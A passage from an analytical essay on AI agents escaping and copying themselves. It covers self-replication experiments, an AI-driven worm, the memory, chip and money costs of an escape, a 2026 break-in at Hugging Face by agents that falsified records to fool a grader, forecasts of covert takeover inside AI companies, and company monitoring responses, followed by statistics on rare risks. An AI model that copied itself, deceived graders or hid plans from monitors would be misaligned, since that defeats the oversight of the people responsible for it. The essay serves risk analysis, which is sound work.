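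The scores of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% in nine months, and all six models are now old. The test was easier than a real escape in one important way, because no model had to steal its own weights from a guarded data centre. The Claude and GPT models could not access their own weights, so they copied Qwen, a smaller Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

Qwen models have copied themselves onto other machines. In one trial, Air and colleagues started a Qwen model on a machine in Canada with a single set of instructions. It broke into a machine in the United States and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes without human help. The researchers had given each target one easy flaw and no defences, but the model had to find and exploit the flaw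 itself.

These results concern what agents can do when asked, and the evidence on whether they would copy themselves unasked is weaker. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes tests in which agents had ordinary jobs, such as keeping a service running on a cluster of computers. According to Air and colleagues' summary, more than half the models tried to copy themselves when the work put them under pressure. Starting a second copy is a sensible way to share a heavy load, so this doesn't show that the models wanted to escape, but an uncontrolled spread could still begin this way.

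Researchers at the University of Toronto and elsewhere built a worm that uses an AI model to work out a separate attack for each machine. It runs the model on chips it has taken over, so it needs no account with an AI company. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, reports that the worm found a weakness about 80% of the time, exploited it 53% of the time and then copied itself 88% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 37% for a full attack. The researchers had supplied tools for the copying, which probably raised the copying rate.

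### What limits copying

Like a virus, an AI system multiplies only if each copy makes more than one working copy on average. In the second and third links of Air and colleagues' laboratory chains, 9% and then 6% of attempts produced a working copy. At those rates, each copy would have to make about 11 to 17 attempts to replace itself, while the Toronto worm would need about three. An agent can make 17 attempts in a day, so the success rate may limit spread less than the supply of suitable machines does.

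A suitable machine needs enough memory for the model. If a model has N weights and each takes up b bytes, it needs at least

M = N × b

bytes of fast memory, plus some working space. The Qwen model that crossed three continents has 27 billion weights. At two bytes each they take up 54 gigabytes, which fits on a single specialised chip with 80 gigabytes. Ordinary office computers and home routers have nothing like that.

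The leading companies do not publish the size of their best models, but a model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 2,000 gigabytes and need at least 25 such chips, closely connected. Sending it over a link of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the transfer would take more than 18 days, giving staff a reasonable chance of noticing.

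The chips also cost money. Clark quotes podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's estimate that $250,000 a year would be 15 times the current market rent for one high-end chip, which puts the rent at about $17,000 a year for one chip and more than $400,000 a year for 25. An escaped agent would have to earn or steal that amount, or break into machines whose owners pay for the chips and probably monitor how heavily the chips are used. There is much less public evidence on whether agents can raise money than on whether they can break into computers.

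The most capable models are also the hardest to copy, but this protection weakens as small models improve. The Qwen model with 27 billion weights succeeded in 33% of its attempts, compared with 19% for a slightly older one with 122 billion. An agent could also leave its own weights behind and use another model's. In Air and colleagues' tests, some of the agents downloaded the public model from the internet, without being prompted to, instead of copying it from the first machine. A large model could start many small ones this way, though they would be less capable than the large model.

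Experts disagreed about how well the Palisade results would apply to guarded networks. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs Palisade, said that the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the test machines to "soft jelly" and said that even moderate monitoring could make the outcome far less scary, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals with AI agents than about agents acting alone.

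O'Reilly's objection is weaker now than it was in May. In July, agents broke into Hugging Face through previously unknown flaws, though its security team noticed the intrusion within days. The incident supports O'Reilly's point about monitoring but not the one about how hard it is to break in.

### How far a fault in shared software can travel

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that protects Windows computers from attack. The incident is a good recent example of how quickly one mistake can do damage on several continents, although it had nothing to do with AI and came from a routine update to a product in service, not from a test.

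The software runs deep inside Windows, so when it failed, the computer crashed and often could not restart. Microsoft estimated that the update crashed 8.5 million machines, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some broadcasters went off the air. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion.

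CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers had already crashed. Staff had to restart many of them by hand and delete the faulty file, and the recovery took days. The file reached these computers without copying itself, because customers had given CrowdStrike permission to change their machines and it sent them all the same file.

An AI agent could do comparable damage if it gained control of such an update system. Agents under test have already tried something similar on a small scale. Mythos 5's malicious package ran on 15 systems before the public library hosting it took it down, and OpenAI's agents attacked another repository. But code in a public library reaches only the people who install it, and it seldom gets as much control over a machine as CrowdStrike's software has. Suppliers can also send an update to a few customers first and stop if those customers' machines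 crash. CrowdStrike began using this precaution more widely after the outage.

Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, worried in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The forecast goes far beyond anything agents have done so far, but the CrowdStrike outage makes the amount less far-fetched, since a fault in fewer than 1% of Windows machines cost billions.

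Mass death would be harder to cause. An agent could kill people by disabling hospitals or power grids, although staff can often work manually for a while. To start a pandemic, it would need someone to make the virus in a laboratory.

### Shutting down every copy

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, grades incidents by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. An incident can rate high on one and low on the other. The CrowdStrike outage was severe but easy to interrupt, because one company could withdraw the update and every machine needed the same repair. The African bees in Brazil spread slowly, but nobody has been able to remove them.

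Copies of an AI agent on many networks would be harder to interrupt than July's agents were. Euronews (2026), reporting on the Palisade study, explained that shutting down one infected computer would not be enough if working copies existed elsewhere. The Toronto worm also has no central machine that defenders could switch off. Programmers stopped the Morris worm of 1988 by sending everyone the same fix, but a worm that generates a new attack for each target would survive many such fixes.

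Defenders would have some advantages too. Each copy of a large model needs scarce chips, and most of these chips belong to companies that know where the chips are and can cut them off. Copies that share work have to communicate, and investigators can trace the traffic. A small model that needs one chip would be much harder to find, but it would probably do less harm.

### Whether small failures will come first

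Kapoor and Narayanan think the events of July support what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents were still bad at hiding their traces when their behaviour became public, and the reaction was fierce even though the harm was small. If AI accidents keep following this pattern, people will have many chances to correct mistakes before one is disastrous.

Kapoor and Narayanan also deny that a rogue agent is catastrophic in itself. They think many safety researchers treat it as a catastrophe because those researchers assume an endless list of dangers would follow. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather name each danger and build a defence against it.

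Ajeya Cotra, who helped METR and Redwood Research investigate the break-in, drew almost the opposite lesson, calling it a major warning that might be the last. The agents had falsified records to fool an automatic grader but had made little effort to fool people, and Cotra believes they could easily have hidden much better if they had tried. In late August, Cotra expected that within about six months agents would probably be able to set up a lasting, covert operation inside an AI company. From there they might weaken the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and slowly take control of the company's research.

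On this path, agents would avoid most of the limits on copying, because the company would supply the chips and electricity and the weights would never have to leave the building. There would also be no outside company like Hugging Face to raise the alarm. Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the covert operation, so it is compatible with readers' objection that most ways of seizing power would still be out of reach by then. The later steps depend on companies and governments handing more and more work to the compromised systems without noticing that they are compromised.

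Kapoor and Narayanan have been right so far that small failures come first. Their optimism also depends on people noticing those failures and responding in time, and the record on that is mixed. No one noticed Irregular's faulty tests for months, and a team at OpenAI saw agents on the internet in late May without understanding what it meant. The investigators from METR and Redwood found the falsified records only on the second-to-last day of their work.

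Both sides could be right at different times. Failures might stay small and visible for a while, then become hidden as agents get better at concealment. The absence of visible failures would then look the same as success. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the companies have done least about this problem. They moved quickly to lock down their tests after the summer, but their ability to detect a loss of control has not improved as quickly.

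Kapoor and Narayanan make the stronger case that an escape is not a catastrophe in itself. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody was hurt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the 2026 incidents at level 2, the middle of a warning scale that runs from 0 to 4. But defending against named dangers works only if the right dangers are named and the defences are ready in time, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking.

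### How companies have responded since July

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 people had signed by the next day, including about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's, and both companies endorsed it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who also signed, reported about 1,337 signatures by early August.

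The letter is good evidence that people inside the companies are worried. It is a modest correction, because the signatories ask for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. The letter is mainly about AI systems speeding up AI research and does not mention escapes from tests. Nate Soares called it soft-pedalling, though a blunter letter would probably have had fewer signatures. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help much against AI that was rapidly improving itself.

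OpenAI's response was more concrete. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. OpenAI also built more isolated sandboxes and divided its networks, so that a single break-in should no longer be enough to reach the internet. Software now monitors the written reasoning of OpenAI's more capable models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If it raises one of the most serious alerts, on-call staff should pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

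These measures directly address what went wrong in July. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved the monitoring by studying this incident, so it was bound to do well on it. The monitoring will be less useful against an agent that keeps its plans out of its written reasoning. Half an hour is also quick for a slow intrusion but not for every kind of failure, as CrowdStrike's 78 minutes showed.

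Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their incidents, but that both were also said to be working on more powerful models. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei also announced on 30 November that Anthropic had slowed down again, delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January.

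The delay was meant mainly to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

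*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, and pre-training is only one source of progress.

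Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to research how to make later models more capable. This second promise may matter more than the first. Lifland estimates that if the waits continued throughout the period of rapid progress, they would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days, which under Lifland's model would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months.

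All these estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a group that wants AI research to pause as soon as possible. They also measure only time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, an agent would find it harder to copy itself out, even if the pause delayed the next model by only three days. Commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the delay was real or just a normal gap between training runs. One replied that an employee would probably expose a fake. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, who may be able to check.

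## How much a record without a worldwide disaster can prove

As far as anyone knows, no test of a rocket, an aircraft or a computer program has done worldwide harm. The most likely exception in any other technology is the 1977 influenza pandemic, but it counts only if it came from a vaccine trial. Even a record with no worldwide harm would be weak evidence about AI if it covered few tests, or tests unlike those of AI systems.

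### The rule of three

If a certain kind of test has gone well 300 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of disaster per test is below about 1 in 100. If the chance were 1%, 300 tests would still all go well about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

The same reasoning lies behind the 3/n limit on an agent's rate of escape attempts. If each test has a chance p of disaster and the tests are independent, the chance that n tests all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is the one that satisfies

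(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is good for more than 30 tests and reasonable for fewer. For 20 tests it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used this rule to warn surgeons about keyhole operations. In the published series they examined, no patient had died or lost a limb from surgical damage to a major blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

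These figures are upper limits, not estimates. A small series has a higher limit because it contains less information, and its surgeons may be as safe as any others. Drug regulators tell companies to use the rule for some side effects that never appeared in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a rare side effect look more common than it is.

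One disaster in 300 tests raises the upper limit on the risk per test only from about 1% to about 1.6%. If the 1977 influenza came from a vaccine trial, it matters more as proof that a test can cause worldwide harm than for its effect on this limit.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and comparable. Three hundred runs of an AI agent in the same sandbox may amount to little more than one test, because a single flaw in the sandbox would affect them all. And 300 safe runs of a weak agent are poor evidence that a much stronger one is safe.

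### Which past tests to count

The chance of an event can depend on how people classify it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as personal degrees of belief. A test of an AI agent, for example, is a test of a new technology, of networked software, and perhaps of something self-spreading.

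This table gives the highest chance of worldwide harm per test that would be consistent with each record at 95% confidence. The numbers of tests are invented because nobody has counted the past tests in any of these classes.

| Comparison class | Past tests (invented) | Limit with no worldwide disaster | Limit if the 1977 influenza counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 6,300 |
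| Self-spreading technologies | 300 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 63 |
| Networked software that could reach outsiders | 20 | 1 in 7 | Not applicable |

Most technology tests could never have done worldwide harm, so adding them to the record lowers the limit without making it more informative. A car in a crash test cannot hurt anyone on another continent, so ten thousand safe crash tests are hardly evidence about a virus. The best reason to count all technologies anyway is that it gives the longest record and makes it harder to pick only the cases that suit an argument. Developers of all kinds also have similar reasons to be careful, such as protecting their own lives, money and reputations.

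Self-spreading technologies are a useful comparison because they resemble the kind of AI accident people fear most. AI agents have already copied models from one machine to another in experiments. The bees and the influenza also belong to this class, and they spread further than the harm from any falling aircraft. However, AI needs scarce computer chips and a virus does not, and infected people can't be sent a software fix as computers can. Some AI accidents would not involve copying, since an agent running in one data centre could crash routers around the world.

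Networked software runs on the same kind of machines as an AI agent, and the same people defend those machines. The Morris worm killed nobody, and programmers stopped it within days, which is somewhat reassuring. But it could not invent a new attack when an old one failed, and few hospitals or power grids depended on the internet in 1988. This class is also very small unless it includes ordinary software tests. There have been a vast number of those, but most of the programs could not affect anyone else's computer, so including them creates the same problem as including car crashes.

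Past accidents cannot settle which class is best for predicting AI accidents. They do suggest that self-spreading things can do harm farther away than wreckage can, but an AI agent resembles all three classes in some way, and nobody knows which resemblance will matter most. To find out, researchers would need a long record of AI accidents to compare with each class's predictions, and with that record they would no longer need the other classes. The incidents of 2026 are the start of such a record, but many of them had a common cause, and the agents are changing quickly.

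Better statistics would not solve this. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* concludes that statistical tools alone can reduce the problem for predictions about many individuals at once, but cannot solve it for a single case.

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff 2023) lists past inventions that might have seemed capable of causing human extinction, none of which did. Under a standard starting assumption, after n inventions that didn't cause extinction, the next one has a 1/(2n + 2) chance of causing it. The estimate depends heavily on how the inventions are counted. Sorting them into ten broad categories gives 4.5%, while counting about 90 of them separately gives 0.5%. The upper limits at 99% confidence are 37% and 5%, respectively.

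The same history therefore yields estimates that differ by a factor of about nine. Freitas-Groff expects them to be too high because they ignore other evidence. They also concern extinction from superhuman AI rather than accidents in testing. Critics call such arguments "reference-class tennis", because each side can answer one class with another. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which class a person has to rely on to get a high or low estimate. That holds for the record of past tests, where getting a very low limit means counting a great many tests that could not have done worldwide harm.

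In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor list accidents that caused mass deaths as one class of events that provides no useful evidence about losing control of superintelligent AI. They contrast this with asteroids, where astronomers can estimate the risk from an impact larger than any they have seen because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how the frequency of impacts falls with size.

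### Whether survivors can trust their own record

If a disaster had killed everyone, nobody would be here to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes history look safer than it was. The "shadow" is the set of past disasters that people could not have observed because they would not have survived them.

Imagine 2,000 planets like the Earth. On each one there is a 50% chance of an enormous volcanic eruption, and intelligent life has only a 10% chance of surviving it. About 1,000 planets have an eruption, and life survives on 100 of those. It also survives on the 1,000 planets without one. Of the 1,100 planets where anyone is left to study the rocks, only 1 in 11 has had an eruption, so the true chance is 5.5 times what the survivors' records suggest. If P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the factor is

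(1 − P + PQ) / Q.

As Q approaches zero, this grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues therefore think people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history for events that would certainly cause extinction. They wrote mainly about natural hazards, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already raised the problem for disasters that would destroy whole planets, including some feared from physics experiments. They tried to get around it by using the date the Earth formed. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, because life on later planets would seldom have had time to evolve before one struck. The Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which is late enough to suggest that these disasters are rare.

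*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), the main published challenge to the anthropic shadow, argues that long survival is good evidence of low risk. Suppose there are 100 safe planets and 100 dangerous ones, and each dangerous planet has a 50% chance per century of a disaster that ends all life there. After ten centuries, life remains on all the safe planets, but there is only about a 10% chance that it remains on any of the dangerous ones. A survivor who did not know which kind of planet they lived on should be almost certain that it was safe.

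Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth and is in no danger from its volcanoes. If Jill learns that life on Earth has lasted a very long time, she should conclude that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack, who lives on Earth, has the same geological evidence. Thomas sees no reason for Jack to reach a different conclusion just because he could not have found a fatal eruption in the Earth's past.

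The factor of 5.5 is calculated correctly, but the calculation starts from a known chance of eruption and works out what survivors would see. Real survivors have to do the reverse and estimate the chance from what they have seen. Once they have counted the eruptions, they learn nothing more about how often eruptions happen from the fact that none was fatal. So if the record is long, they can treat the observed frequency as a reasonable estimate.

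Thomas probably has the better argument, though some doubts remain. In a forum discussion that Rose (2024) started about the paper, readers worked out that a version of the shadow might survive if there are many inhabited planets and people make unusual assumptions about which observers to compare themselves with. One reader, Trammell, replied that nobody seems to have defended those assumptions.

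For most kinds of worldwide harm, the dispute makes no difference. If a virus from a vaccine trial killed 50 million people, billions would survive to record it. Q and the factor would then both be 1, however common such accidents were, so observer selection cannot explain why the record contains so few of them.

It could matter only for accidents that kill everyone, such as the one Yudkowsky and Soares predict. Even for those, Thomas's argument is little reassurance about AI, because people have survived volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years but have no experience of living alongside AI systems far more capable than themselves.

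### Whether the first atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might set the air on fire. The heat could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, releasing more heat and fusing more nuclei until the whole atmosphere had burned. People had set off many explosions without this happening, but none had been nearly hot enough to count as evidence.

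Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project, called the possibility of setting the planet on fire "the ultimate catastrophe". Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take the chance. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Teller took the concern to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, head of the project's theoretical division. They concluded that it would not happen, and the first test, code-named Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

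Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a 1946 report, LA-602. They reasoned that the fire could spread only if each newly heated region of air gained energy faster than it lost it. Fusion would supply the energy. Most of the loss would be radiation from hot electrons, because air is transparent enough to let it escape. They calculated both rates over a range of temperatures. Where they were unsure, they chose assumptions that made the danger look worse, such as a very high chance that colliding nitrogen nuclei would react.

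The energy losses were greater than the energy gains at every temperature considered. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, and at a little over 100 billion degrees the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But to heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would need to split the atoms in roughly 1,500 tonnes of material, and the Trinity bomb split the atoms in little more than a kilogram. In a larger fireball, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons and carry away still more of their energy.

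The report still recommended further work because the argument was complicated and the physicists had few measurements to support it. The chemist James Conant, who watched the Trinity test, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash lasted so long.

AI developers have no comparable theory. The nearest equivalent is probably the reproduction number for an escaped agent, but that depends on how good the agent is at breaking into computers and how well people defend them. Unlike the properties of nitrogen, which have not changed since 1945, both of these can change within months.

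### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Eight years after LA-602, scientists from the same laboratory badly underestimated the Castle Bravo bomb, although they knew that a mistake could be serious. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Bravo as an example of a general problem. A calculation gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its argument is sound. The full chance is

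P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A),

where X means that the disaster happens, A that the argument is sound, and ¬A that it is flawed. P(X | A) is the chance of disaster if the argument is sound.

In their main example, a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious error. If it does, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. The full chance is then

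(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of error is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Physicists may make fewer mistakes, but many errors never lead to a retraction.

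An argument can fail because of an error in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was only 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody then knew that radioactivity helped to keep it hot. Bravo's designers had the right theory but an incomplete model. In 1999 NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

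The problem is worst when the calculated risk is extremely small. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, some people feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who had analysed the danger, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if the calculation was right, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument was far larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

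An earlier safety analysis for an American collider put one risk below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument ignored observer selection. Ord and colleagues treat this as a real flaw that experts had missed. If Thomas is right, the original argument was sound on this point and the correction was mistaken. Either way, experts got an important part of a safety argument wrong.

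The formula's weakness is that it requires a guess at the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total chance of disaster in the main example falls to about two in a billion. An activity is not dangerous just because a proof of its safety contains a mistake, so the example is a good reason to distrust the figure of one in a billion, but not to believe that the true risk is one in a million.

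Independent arguments can reduce the problem. Mangano and a colleague gave three reasons to think that black holes from the Geneva collider would be harmless. Several theories predicted that they would evaporate almost at once. If they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth. If that was wrong too, the long lives of certain dense stars implied that such black holes would grow too slowly to matter. If each argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong and they were fully independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be 1 in a billion. The arguments share some physics, though, so the real chance is higher.

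The same reasoning applies to a sandbox. An engineer might calculate that an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of getting out if the software works as designed, but that figure would not cover an unknown flaw like the one in OpenAI's July sandbox. A second barrier of a different kind, such as physically disconnecting the computers, would help even if the engineer had misjudged the first.

The formula also lowers estimates that are close to certainty. If an argument implies a 99% chance of an AI catastrophe, but there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is about 72%. The 30% and the 10% are guesses. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that no model can estimate the chance that the model itself is wrong.
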